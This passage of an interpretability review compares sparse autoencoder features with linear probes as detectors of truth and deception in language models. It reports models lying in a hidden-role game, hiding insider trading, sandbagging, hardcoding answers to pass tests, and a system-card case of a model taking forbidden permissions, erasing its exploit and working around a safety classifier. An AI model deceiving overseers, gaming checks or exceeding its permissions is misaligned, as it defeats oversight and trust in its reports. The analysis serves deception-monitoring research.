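The decomposition also depends on the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that when all activations lie along one direction v, a dictionary can rebuild them perfectly from two features that lean away from v on opposite sides, because the sideways parts cancel. Another dictionary can do the same with features that lean in an unrelated plane. If every feature is 80 degrees from v, its cosine with v is only 0.17, and the largest cosine between the two dictionaries is 0.03. Ablating one of the two active features would remove half of the activation along v and push it sideways by 2.8 times its original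 length. A real dictionary has to rebuild many different activations, which leaves much less freedom. Even so, a low rank in one dictionary is weak evidence about how the model itself represents truth.

### Features aligned with the probe and features that affect the answer

For the second ranking, Tiwari and colleagues measured how sensitive the answer is to each feature. Their measure of the answer is the margin

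M = logit(True) − logit(False)

where a logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token. They computed the derivative of M with respect to each feature's activity and averaged its absolute value over the statements.

| Length of each list | Features on both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

The overlap is far above chance but covers only 11 to 14 percent of either list. The Spearman correlation, which compares the two orderings as a whole, is 0.10.

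The overlap is easier to interpret once the derivative is written out. A feature enters the activation only through fᵢdᵢ, so by the chain rule

∂M/∂fᵢ = g·dᵢ

where g is the gradient of M with respect to the activation. The second ranking is therefore also a ranking by alignment, with g in place of w. The vector g is a reading direction, since it describes what the later layers respond to near the current activation, while t_G is a writing direction. The two can differ a good deal even in a model that relies on its representation of truth, so a small overlap doesn't show that the probe has found something the model ignores.

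Neither ranking measures how active a feature is. The correlation between gradient sensitivity and average activity was only 0.07. Tiwari and colleagues report the features' ranks but not their cosine similarities with the probe, so it is unclear how closely even the best-aligned feature matches the probe's direction.

### Ablating 16 features at a time

Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of 16 features to find out which ones affect the answer, counting how often the reply changed between "True" and "False". The shared set contains features that rank high on both lists. The two top 100s have only 12 features in common, so finding 16 shared features requires longer lists.

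They chose another set with a learned mask. Each feature gets a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights so that the sum of aᵢfᵢ(w·dᵢ) comes close to the probe's real score, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. The mask therefore depends on both a feature's activity (fᵢ) and its alignment with the probe (w·dᵢ). Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features are among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

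| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

These are averages over five runs of 600 statements. In a separate comparison, removing all of t_G flipped 18.1 percent of answers. All the replies were still either "True" or "False".

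Ablating the features most aligned with the probe changed its score about three times as much as ablating the shared features, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit can't explain why fewer answers flipped, because ablating the most aligned features removed 13.9 percent of the activation's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared features. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that many features aligned with a probe mainly affect the probe's output, and that the geometry of the weights alone doesn't identify the features a model uses.

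The mask results favour the probe more than that conclusion suggests. The mask's 16 features had the largest effect on both the probe's score and the model's answers. They flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction did, even though the mask had no information about the model's replies. After accounting for how active the features are, those that affect this probe's score also seem to affect the model's answers.

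Tiwari and colleagues trained the mask on the full set of deceptive prompts and do not report a held-out test for it. Its formula also has no constant term, so it could select features that are about equally active on every prompt just because they supply part of the average score. Ablating such features might flip answers without removing anything specific to truth. The paper also compares how often edits flip answers, but two edits with equal rates can flip different answers, so the comparison doesn't measure the causal similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues define.

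The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive on any given token, so removing 16 random ones usually changes almost nothing. Random features with similar activity levels would have been a fairer comparison. Ranking features by fᵢ(g·dᵢ), the usual first-order estimate of an ablation's effect, would also have shown whether the gradient ranking does poorly only because it ignores activity.

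In repeated runs, ablating the shared features still flipped the most answers, followed by the probe-only features (those high on the probe's list but not on the gradient list) and then random features. The gap narrowed when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. With 28 features in each set, the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, the probe-only features 8.5 percent and the random features 1.0 percent.

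The flip rate for shared features rose to 27 percent with 54 features and 31 percent with 96, then fell to 10 percent with all 126. The lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the effect. The 31 percent peak is well above the 18.1 percent for the whole probe direction, so the larger sets must also remove something outside that direction that affects the answer.

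Removing t_G left more than four fifths of the answers unchanged, perhaps because the model has other ways to represent whether a statement is true. Bürger and colleagues removed both t_G and t_P from Llama 3 8B's activations and could still train a probe that separated true from false statements about cities. That probe did not work on other topics, which suggests the model has topic-specific directions correlated with truth.

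### Why ablation doesn't restore honesty

Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 shared features on 800 statements, and the model's accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. If the features were part of how the model lies, one might expect removing them to raise accuracy instead.

| Reply before ablation | "True" afterwards | "False" afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "True" (710) | 624 | 86 |
| "False" (90) | 4 | 86 |

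Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry the signal t_G, which counts as evidence for "True". Removing them weakens that evidence and moves the answer towards "False", whatever the correct answer is. This can correct a lie when the statement is false, but when the statement is true, the model switches from a correct answer to the false one that the deceptive instruction asked for.

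In the published totals, correct answers fell from 322 to 264. For the totals to add up, at least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" must have been on true statements, and at most 16 can have corrected a lie, so the ablation made the model follow the instruction to deceive more often.

Of the 800 replies, 710 were "True" to begin with, so only 90 could have flipped from "False" to "True". Of the answers that could flip in each direction, 12.1 percent (86 of 710) went from "True" to "False" and 4.4 percent (4 of 90) went from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction of the flips as a sign that the features are causal, but the difference between these rates is much less striking than the difference between 86 and 4.

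At the starting point, only 90 replies were "False", so at least 388 of the 478 wrong answers were "True" in response to a false statement. Much of the supposed deception may therefore have been a general tendency to answer "True".

An edit that only made "True" less likely could produce a similar table, but the pattern of changed answers gives some support to Tiwari and colleagues' explanation. Whatever the mix of true and false statements, more than 21 percent of the correct "True" answers changed, compared with at most about 4 percent of the incorrect ones. We would expect this if the features were active mainly on true statements. However, the deceptive instruction already pulls answers to true statements towards "False", so those answers may have been closer to changing before the edit. Asking the same questions with the meanings of "True" and "False" swapped would help separate the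 two explanations.

The effect also varied by subject. On a balanced set of 840 statements, the overall flip rate was 8.1 percent. It reached 24.3 percent for Spanish translations and was zero for two of the twelve categories, animal classes and negated statements about inventors. Summed over the categories, 44 of 420 affirmative statements flipped, compared with 24 of 420 negated ones. Ideally, a direction meant to represent truth regardless of polarity would not show this difference, although the model may just be more confident about some kinds of statement.

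The experiment covers one model, one layer and one dictionary. The researchers selected features by alignment, gradient and contribution to the probe's score, and never used the features' autolabels. Some of the 16 shared features might have labels that mention deception, or they might respond to factual correctness or to prompts that ask for a one-word reply. The results therefore show how a truth probe relates to sparse features, but not whether a feature labeled "deception" would be among the important ones.

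### Logistic regression and unstable feature lists

Long and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe, but Tiwari and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because the 30 features with the largest weights changed a great deal with the strength of the penalty. They fitted the probe with no penalty and with three strengths of penalty. Of the 30 features found with no penalty, 23 were still in the top 30 with the weakest penalty, 18 with the middle one, and only 4 with the strongest. Training accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent in all four cases.

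(The paper gives these overlaps as Jaccard indices of 0.62, 0.43 and 0.07. The Jaccard index is the number of shared items divided by the number of items on either list, so 4 shared features out of 56 distinct ones gives 0.07.)

This result may matter more for deception probes than the ablations do. Deception probes are also typically trained with logistic regression, and the penalty settings differ widely between studies. Two such probes could classify the same responses equally well and still give almost entirely different lists of sparse features. The features a deception probe appears to rely on would then depend partly on the penalty used to train it.

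Tiwari and colleagues avoided choosing a penalty by using t_G, which has no penalty to set. They could also have applied the covariance correction to each set of weights before ranking the features. The correction made Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe directions more stable, so it would probably have made the feature lists more stable too.

### A probe that depends mostly on reconstruction error

The decomposition is informative only if the features carry most of the probe's signal. Tiwari and colleagues also tried the decomposition on a deception probe that Taufeeque and colleagues released for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. For this test, which involved reward hacking in code, they used the probe to score correct programs and programs with hardcoded answers. The hardcoded programs pass the tests the model can see but fail the hidden ones.

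| What the probe scores | Probe margin | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 3.84 | 100% |
| Rebuilt activation | 1.00 | 26% |
| Reconstruction error | 2.84 | 74% |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the rebuilt activations and almost none on the original ones. Ablating the mask's top 50 features instead flipped 32.7 percent and 2.1 percent. The results differ because the probe's margin is smaller on the rebuilt activations. If the ablated features contribute 1.5 to the score, for example, removing them lowers the margin from 1.00 to −0.50 on the rebuilt activation, which flips the prediction, but from 3.84 to 2.34 on the original, which doesn't. The experiment measures only the probe's predictions, so it doesn't show whether the features affect the code that the model writes.

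Tiwari and colleagues treat the result as a boundary case and recommend checking first that the probe's signal survives reconstruction. Without that check, the rebuilt activations would make it seem that a few dozen features explain the probe. For the truth probe in Gemma, they report a more general check, in which the rebuilt activations had an average cosine of 0.89 with the originals and a normalised squared error of 0.21. Neither number measures how much of the probe's signal survives, because an error that is small overall can still be concentrated along w. Ablating 16 of the features changed the probe's score considerably, which shows that part of the signal passes through them.

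A mismatch between models may have contributed to the loss in Qwen. The Qwen3-8B dictionaries were trained on activations from the base model (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026), while the probe was applied to the chat-tuned version. A distinction that became important during tuning might have no good match among the base model's features.

However, a dictionary trained on the right model may not solve the problem entirely. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes for harmful requests at the same layer of the same Gemma model that Tiwari and colleagues used. They trained one probe on the original activations and another on activations rebuilt by the dictionary. The second probe did worse by 0.002 on new prompts of the same kind and by 0.048 on prompts from different sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data reduced the 0.048 loss only to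 0.039. These losses can't be compared directly with the 74 percent in Qwen, because a probe trained afresh on rebuilt activations can use whatever related information is left, while a fixed probe loses everything that its weights took from the reconstruction error.

Reconstruction error is also partly systematic. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. A linear probe can use systematic error of this kind, and a larger autoencoder won't necessarily capture the missing signal in its features.

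### Components that carry over between kinds of deception

Ranking by a probe's weights can also fail when the goal is to detect a new kind of deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) broke activations into principal components instead of sparse features. They trained probes at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play scenarios where the model had a chance to lie, then tested them on three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In one, the model decides whether to report its own insider trading. In another, it has already hidden the trade and someone asks it to confirm that it did nothing wrong. The third covers sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

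The ordinary probe transferred unevenly to new datasets, but a probe using a subset of the first 100 principal components of the role-play data could do much better. Yoo and Skapars chose the subset by repeatedly adding the component that most improved detection on the new dataset. They still fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data.

| AUROC | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
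| Ordinary role-play probe | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe on the best components found | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Probe trained on the new dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The searches kept 15 and 14 components on average. They used labelled examples from the new dataset, so the middle row is an estimate of what is possible, not a result a monitor could achieve on unfamiliar data. The ordinary probe already scored 0.874 on the confirmation questions, which left little room for improvement.

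Using only the components that the role-play probe weighted most did no better than using the full activation. Choosing components by the weights of a probe trained on the new dataset worked fairly well for the insider trading report but did worse than random on sandbagging. A component can separate the classes well in the new dataset and still worsen the probe's predictions if training on the role-play data gives it the wrong sign or weight.

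Choosing components by their descriptions worked better. GPT-5-mini read the eight examples at each end of every component, described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6, the highest rating given, in two separate runs. A probe on these components reached 0.881 on the insider trading report and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 78 and 25 percent of the gap to the search. One of the 19 contrasts denial and deflection with giving details, and another represents hedged, defensive wording like that used in public relations. According to GPT-5-mini's explanations, honest speakers also deny things and hedge, so even the better components may track ways of speaking that often accompany deception.

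Yoo and Skapars compared their components with a sparse autoencoder only by geometry. They measured how closely each component aligned with its best-matching decoder direction, and with its ten best matches on average. Both measures declined steadily from the first components, which account for most of the variation, to the later ones. Their rank correlations with the component's number were −0.86 and −0.92. Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the components, so they have no evidence that the model uses them when it deceives.

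The components that helped with transfer mostly came later in the order, among those that single sparse features match less well. The 15 components with the largest weights in the role-play probe have a median position of 8. In the lists found by searching, the median positions are 62 for the insider trading report, 71 for the confirmation questions and 46 for sandbagging. Kumar needed only the first 20 components to reach an AUROC of at least 0.98 within one dataset, but that test did not require the probe to work on another kind of deception.

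Part of the decline in alignment is expected, because decoder directions tend to point where activations vary most. Several features combined could also represent a component that no single feature matches. Still, if the same pattern holds for other models, searching for the one feature closest to a deception probe would tend to find what the probe learned about its training scenarios, and could easily miss the part of the probe that works on new ones.

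## Whether features labelled deception are active when a model lies

A feature's label usually comes from text the model read. To use the feature as a lie detector, researchers need to know whether it is active when the model itself lies. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues tested this by having models play a game that rewards lying and checking whether features whose labels mention deception were active.

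### A game built to produce a lie

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden roles. The model plays the Fascist Leader, with one ally and three Liberal opponents, and its side wins immediately if the players elect it president. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and the new president can pardon offenders.

DeLeeuw and colleagues wrote a transcript of the first five rounds, including the model's own speeches, and the model takes over in round 6, when three players have nominated it. Player 2 asks the model which party it belongs to and warns that silence will count as an admission. Researchers can check an answer such as "I am a Liberal" against the model's assigned role, so there is little doubt about which answers are false.

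The prompt contains no instruction to lie, so lying here is closer to strategic than to instructed deception. However, it opens with an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win", and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results therefore provide no evidence about spontaneous lying. Bluffing is also normal in such games, so the model may represent its answer as good play rather than deceit.

All 38 models lied at least once in the 2 to 30 trials each was given. This doesn't show that they all lie often, since a model that lies in only 10 percent of games has a 96 percent chance of lying at least once in 30. The larger models lied in 90 to 100 percent of trials. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, listed in the appendix as 2 lies in 10 trials. But this figure may reflect lost records, since only 2 of 10 Grok trials were left after an account closed, according to a note to the results chart. Lying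 did not depend on the political theme, because all six models tested on a version with Snails and Slugs also lied at least once.

### Inactive deception features and an active secrecy feature

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a shortened version of the game on a Gemma 2 model and examined features from Gemma Scope.

| Feature | Autolabel | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | Deception and betrayal | Mostly inactive |
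| 6442 | Deception and manipulation | Mostly inactive |
| 1741 | Falsehoods in political speech | Mostly inactive |
| 10248 | Misinformation in news contexts | Mostly inactive |
| 5665 | Secrecy in interactions | Reliably active |

They found the same four features inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier study, in which an AI stockbroker hides its insider trading from its managers. Narrow labels can't fully explain why the features were inactive. The first two labels are general enough to cover a false claim about one's role, and in the version with Liberals and Fascists, the lie is itself a falsehood in a political speech.

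The evidence is thin, though, because the paper doesn't report how many lies the researchers examined, how active the features were or which tokens they were measured on. It gives feature numbers without naming the layer, and every layer's dictionary has its own feature 14971. It also gives the model's size as 8 billion parameters, but Google never released Gemma 2 in that size. An appendix says that features 14971, 1741 and 5665 "are consistently flagged". If "flagged" means active, this contradicts the main result, but it may only mean that the keyword search kept returning them.

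The secrecy feature (5665) is hard to interpret without comparison games in which the model tells the truth. The prompt describes hidden roles and secret loyalties, so a feature for secrecy could be active whatever the model says. A simple control would be to make the model a Liberal and ask the same question, so that the same answer, "I am a Liberal", would be true. If the feature were equally active in both games, it would be responding to the game's setting rather than to the lie.

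The rules might also activate the other four features. The full prompt introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections", so a feature for the subject of deception should be active on that line even if it is inactive on the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activity on the prompt separately.

### Turning the labelled features up and down

DeLeeuw and colleagues also used Goodfire's steering tool to try to stop Llama 3.3 70B from telling the lie in the Snails and Slugs version. They describe the tool's scale as running from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which turns it up to its maximum. They tried more than 100 hand-picked features covering deception, dishonesty, scheming, identity and the concealment of agendas.

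Turning down any one deception feature on its own did not stop the model from lying. When "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was steered at either −1 or +1, the model claimed to be a Snail. With "Deceptive or manipulative tricks", it lied at −1 and became incoherent at +1. In a check of the steering tool, suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

An appendix lists three exceptions:

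- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

The last exception is the best evidence that a feature with a deception label can affect lying, but it works in only one direction, and the paper gives no counts for it.

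The failures to stop the lie are weaker evidence than they seem, because suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report whether the Llama features were active during the lies. If they weren't, the trials only repeat the Gemma finding that labelled features are inactive, and don't show that the features have no influence when active. The model may also have had several features that do the same job, as in Bricken and colleagues' backdoored model, where clamping a single feature was not enough.

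DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the features needed for lying are also needed to play the game. Some of the edits that made the model incoherent may have removed its ability to lie along with many other abilities. Researchers could test this by applying the same edits to a model playing a Liberal and checking whether its honest speeches also become incoherent.

### Trading and refusing

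In their insider-trading experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and looked at all the features together. They sorted a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model's responses to the 149 prompts into those that carried out the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and everything else, which they called refusals. They then plotted the responses using t-SNE, which places similar points close together on a flat map, and found that trades and refusals formed separate clusters.

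The paper concludes that unlabelled activity separates deceptive responses from compliant ones, but it counts a response as deceptive if the model makes the trade, which is not a lie. In the original scenario, the stockbroker deceives its manager later, when explaining the trade. A refusal that gives a false reason would still count as compliant. A test of deception would use only the runs in which the model traded, and compare reports that hide the tip with reports that disclose it.

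The top features concern securities and trade code, as expected in a share order. They come from the dictionary for the 8B model, but the 70B model produced the responses, so they seem to show how the 8B model represented the text, not the 70B model's state when it made the trade.

A map with two clusters also doesn't measure how well the features would classify new responses. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out prompts or results for a linear probe on the same activations. Such a probe would probably separate orders from refusals too, and counting words such as "shares" might work just as well. Without these baselines, the experiment can't show that sparse features contributed anything. DeLeeuw's later work on a much smaller model, *nanochat-d32 Deception SAE Batch* (2026), does include a probe.

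### Features active during real cover-ups

By contrast, evidence from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) suggests that deception features often respond to deception as a subject. Anthropic used contrasting pairs of examples to select features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then monitored them during training. It flagged transcripts on which a feature's highest activity was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline then had to remove groups of transcripts in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.

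Anthropic also examined two cases in which an early version of the model broke a rule and then covered it up. In one, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and designed its exploit to erase itself. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model ran the cleanup commands, and a feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as it wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

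In the other case, a database search accidentally returned the answer that the model had been told not to look up. No concerning features were active during the search, but features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation became active when the model submitted the leaked value with a confidence interval it had widened to avoid suspicion.

But the model was also writing about concealment by then. It reasoned that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and in the first case it called its own plan "sneaky". A feature that responds to such language would become active at the same time. A third transcript is harder to explain this way. After a safety classifier had blocked a dangerous setting, the model left the setting out of a script and added a comment telling the user to switch it on at launch. Features for secrecy and evasion were active as it wrote the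 comment, although the text didn't mention concealment. According to Anthropic, other evidence suggested that the model saw this workaround as legitimate, so the features may have represented getting around a check without intent to deceive.

These are a few selected transcripts, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the same features stayed inactive during other cover-ups. But they show that features with such names can be active while a model conceals something, which DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly failed to find. The difference could come from the models, the dictionaries, how the features were chosen or whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

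### What an instruction to deceive changes

Long and colleagues used the data to select the features. They gave models a truthful, neutral or deceptive instruction, asked them whether statements were true, and studied the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct just before the answer. The deceptive instruction calls the model "a dishonest AI assistant" and tells it to assess the statement incorrectly.

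Linear probes could predict the instructed answer, "True" or "False", under all three instructions. At the best layer for each condition, the probes based on Bürger and colleagues' truth direction reached these accuracies, where guessing gives about 50 percent:

| Instruction | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 84% | 86% |
| Neutral | 86% | 86% |
| Deceptive | 80% | 87% |

Sparse features changed a great deal under the deceptive instruction. Long and colleagues averaged each feature's activity over a dataset and compared the averages between instructions. The truthful and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 at every layer of Llama and shared more than 80 percent of their active features. Between the truthful and deceptive averages, both the similarity and the overlap fell sharply around layers 10 to 16.

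It would be easy to conclude that sparse features detect deception and probes miss it. But the two measurements isolate different parts of the activation. As a simplified model, suppose that

h = μ + τt + sq + τsr

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 under the truthful instruction and −1 under the deceptive one. The vector t represents the statement's truth, and q represents the instruction. The vector r represents the instructed answer, because τs is +1 exactly when that answer is "True". If true and false statements are equally common, the averages are as follows.

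| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Truthful minus deceptive instruction | 2q |
| True minus false statements, truthful instruction | 2(t + r) |
| True minus false statements, deceptive instruction | 2(t − r) |

Long and colleagues' comparison of features isolates q. They trained separate probes for each instruction, so q is constant within each training set and can't help the probe. Either result could hold without the other. (The averages of real features don't cancel quite so neatly, because the encoder isn't linear.)

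The probes are also not deception probes, because none was trained on both instructions. To compare probes with sparse autoencoder features on these data, researchers would need to train a probe to tell the two instructions apart and check whether its direction matches the features that changed.

Long and colleagues suggest that the factual signal survives the deceptive instruction because a single plane predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions. Probes trained separately for each instruction can't establish this. A better test would apply the probe trained on the truthful condition to the deceptive one. In the simplified model, the probe's score for true statements minus its score for false ones would then be 2(‖t‖² − ‖r‖²). This is positive if the probe mainly responds to the statement's truth and negative if it mainly responds to the upcoming answer.

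Long and colleagues also picked out the two features at each layer that changed most between instructions. On general claims, Llama's top features were close to binary, highly active under one instruction and suppressed under the other. Some switched off under the deceptive instruction and others switched on. The paper describes this as features flipping sign, but a feature's activity can't be negative, and each layer has a separate dictionary. Long and colleagues call these features "deception-associated", but they don't report the features' autolabels or ablate them.

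A feature that responds to the instruction to deceive would produce this pattern whether or not the model lies. The models did not always follow that instruction. On general claims, Llama was right 77 percent of the time when told to be truthful. If it had reversed its belief every time it was told to deceive, it would have been right about 23 percent of the time, but it was right 30 percent. These figures suggest that it did not follow the instruction in roughly one reply in eight. Only an instruction feature, not a lie feature, should be active on those replies, but Long and colleagues don't analyse them separately.

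A second control would have the model give the same answers as when it lies, but without deceit. Researchers could tell the model to write "False" for a correct statement and "True" for an incorrect one, as an agreed code. If the same features were active, they would represent reversed answers rather than dishonesty.

### Forty-three features for concealment

An independent researcher compared features in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a system that scores its answers and to conceal that it does so. The data consisted of 3,573 prompts, each with one response that conceals this objective and one that admits it. The researcher ran the responses through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over each response, and encoded the average with Goodfire's dictionary of 65,536 features.

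With that many features, about 3,300 would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. Forty-three features passed the corrected threshold, and the researcher reports that they were more active on concealing responses. One of the five examples listed has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above that threshold, so the count may need checking. The main result doesn't depend on that feature, since another has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰.

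A feature can have such a tiny p-value and still separate the two groups poorly, because a test on thousands of examples can reliably detect differences too small to be useful for judging a single response. The published code uses a two-sample test, and with 3,573 responses in each group, this p-value corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.27. If the activity levels were normally distributed, the AUROC would be only about 0.58. For the feature with the largest listed difference in averages, d is about 0.15 and the AUROC, under the same assumption, is about 0.54.

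The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone. The researcher takes this to mean the signal is confined to the response. Dilution could also explain the result, because the tokens before the response are the same in both versions and averaging over them shrinks the difference.

Averaging before encoding can also hide a feature completely. Suppose e·h + a is 5 on one token and −1 on the other 99. The feature is strongly active on that one token, but the average is −0.94, which the encoder turns into zero. A feature that is active only on the few words containing the lie could therefore be missing from the 43.

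The researcher repeated the analysis on the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective, to find out how much of the difference came from training.

| Feature | Difference in trained model | Difference in original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Any difference in the original model must come from the text itself. For feature 53054, that difference is half of the total. This feature responds to openings such as "That's an excellent question", followed by a change of subject. Feature 6725 responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Both are common ways to avoid a question, but they also appear in honest responses, and neither feature's description mentions deception.

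Feature 33404 is more interesting because the difference appears only after training, but it still may not represent concealment. The response pairs seem to come from the data used to train the model, with the concealing version as the preferred one, so the feature could mark text that the model has learned to favour. The published code also feeds in each response without the question before it. The study therefore measures activations while the model reads a finished response, not while it generates a concealing one.

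Despite these limits, the study suggests that the features that differ most between concealment and confession may have labels about politeness or self-description, which a search for "deception" would miss. Ma and colleagues' word-insertion test would be a good next step. If adding "That's an excellent question" to an honest confession activates feature 53054, the feature represents that phrase rather than concealment.

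### Why a deception feature may be inactive during a lie

When a feature labelled deception is inactive during a lie, there are several possible reasons, and different experiments would distinguish them.

| Possible reason | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | The feature stays inactive on newly written text that fits the label |
| The feature represents deception as a subject | It is active on stories about deceit and on the game's rules, but no more active on a false "I am a Liberal" than on a true one |
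| The signal is spread over many features | No single feature separates lies from honest answers, but a weighted sum of many features does so in new games |
| The researchers read the wrong tokens or layer | The feature separates lying from honest games at other tokens, or a similar feature does so at another layer |

The Gemma features could plausibly be responding to deception as a topic, since their autolabels come from passages of general text. That would fit the distinction Templeton and colleagues drew between knowing about lies and telling them. It is equally possible that the labels are wrong, because DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report testing them on new text.

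Many weak features could together carry a strong signal. If k features are independent and each separates the classes by d, the best weighted sum separates them by d√k. Forty-three independent features with d = 0.27 would together have a d of about 1.8 and an AUROC of about 0.89. Real features overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Moustafa and colleagues found that probes on all the sparse features at one layer of Gemma-2-27B usually did about as well as probes on the full activations, or slightly worse, which suggests that the features together keep most of the signal. But the signal isn't always spread over many features. Two individual features detect deception in Among Us, another game with hidden roles.

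If a deception feature appears inactive when a model lies, the easiest explanation to check is that researchers measured it at the wrong tokens or layer. The model might represent its decision to lie at the end of the prompt or in its written reasoning, and then produce the false sentence with features for ordinary speech. To check, researchers could plot the feature's activity over the entire transcript, including the tokens before the false sentence, but they would need to repeat this at several layers.

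All of these explanations assume that the model represents a lie differently from an honest answer, which a probe could help test. If a probe trained on some games separates lies from honest answers in others, but no combination of features can, the signal missing from the features is probably in the reconstruction error. If the probe fails too, the model may represent both answers alike, as moves in a game. *The Secret Agenda* has no probe baseline, so an inactive feature could mean either that the dictionary is poor or that the model doesn't represent lying separately.

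### Comparing features and probes token by token

No published study appears to correlate the activity of features labelled deception with a deception probe's scores on the same tokens. DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't train a probe. Long and colleagues used both probes and features, but they took activations from only one token per prompt and trained the probes to predict the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* also uses activations from only one token, and it doesn't use the feature labels. The study of concealment averages over whole responses.

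The game would be a convenient setting for this comparison. Researchers could run it with the model as a Fascist and as a Liberal, and record the probe's score and each labelled feature's activity at every token of the speech. They should calculate the correlation separately for lying and honest games. Otherwise, a probe and a feature that are both higher throughout the lying games would be correlated even if they respond to different words.

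A high correlation within the lies could still mean either that the feature and the probe both detect deception or that both respond to an evasive style. Kumar concludes that probes trained on narrow contrasts seem to rely on hedging, shorter responses and changes in tone, so a feature for polite deflection could closely match such a probe. Comparing evasive but honest speeches with blunt lies would show whether the agreement depends on evasive style.

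## Detection accuracy of sparse features against raw activations

Most comparisons between sparse features and linear probes are about accuracy. Researchers train both on the same labelled examples and compare their AUROCs on new ones. Features usually match probes or score somewhat lower. But across reports, "features" refers to three different detectors, which can give very different results on the same data.

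### Three detectors from one dictionary

A single feature with a threshold is the simplest. Researchers could, for instance, flag every response on which a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" exceeds some activity level. They can also train a classifier on a few chosen features, usually the ones whose average activity differs most between honest and deceptive examples. Or they can train a classifier on every feature in the dictionary. Both classifiers compute

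score = u₁f₁ + u₂f₂ + … + uₖfₖ + b

and researchers fit the weights u to labelled examples, as they do for a probe. Only the single-feature detector can do without labels, and only if researchers trust its autolabel.

How much these detectors differ depends on how the dictionary divides up the signal. Suppose 100 independent features each separate lies from honest answers by a Cohen's d of 0.2, so that the best combination of k features has a d of 0.2√k. In another dictionary, a single feature carries the whole signal, with a d of 2. If the scores follow bell curves and the encoder loses nothing, the AUROCs are:

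| Detector | Signal spread over 100 features | Signal in one feature |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 16 features | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| All features | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe on raw activations | 0.92 | 0.92 |

If a probe on all the features detects deception more accurately than a single feature does, the signal is likely spread across several features. Higher accuracy from a probe on the raw activations than from the probe on all the features suggests that the encoder has lost information, or that there were too few examples to fit a weight for every feature.

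A classifier on features can also beat a linear probe. If one feature computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(−x), their sum is |x|, which no linear probe can compute from the activation. The encoder can thus put information already in the activation into a form that a simple classifier can use.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of its results use Gemma 2 9B activations from layer 20 at the last token of each text.

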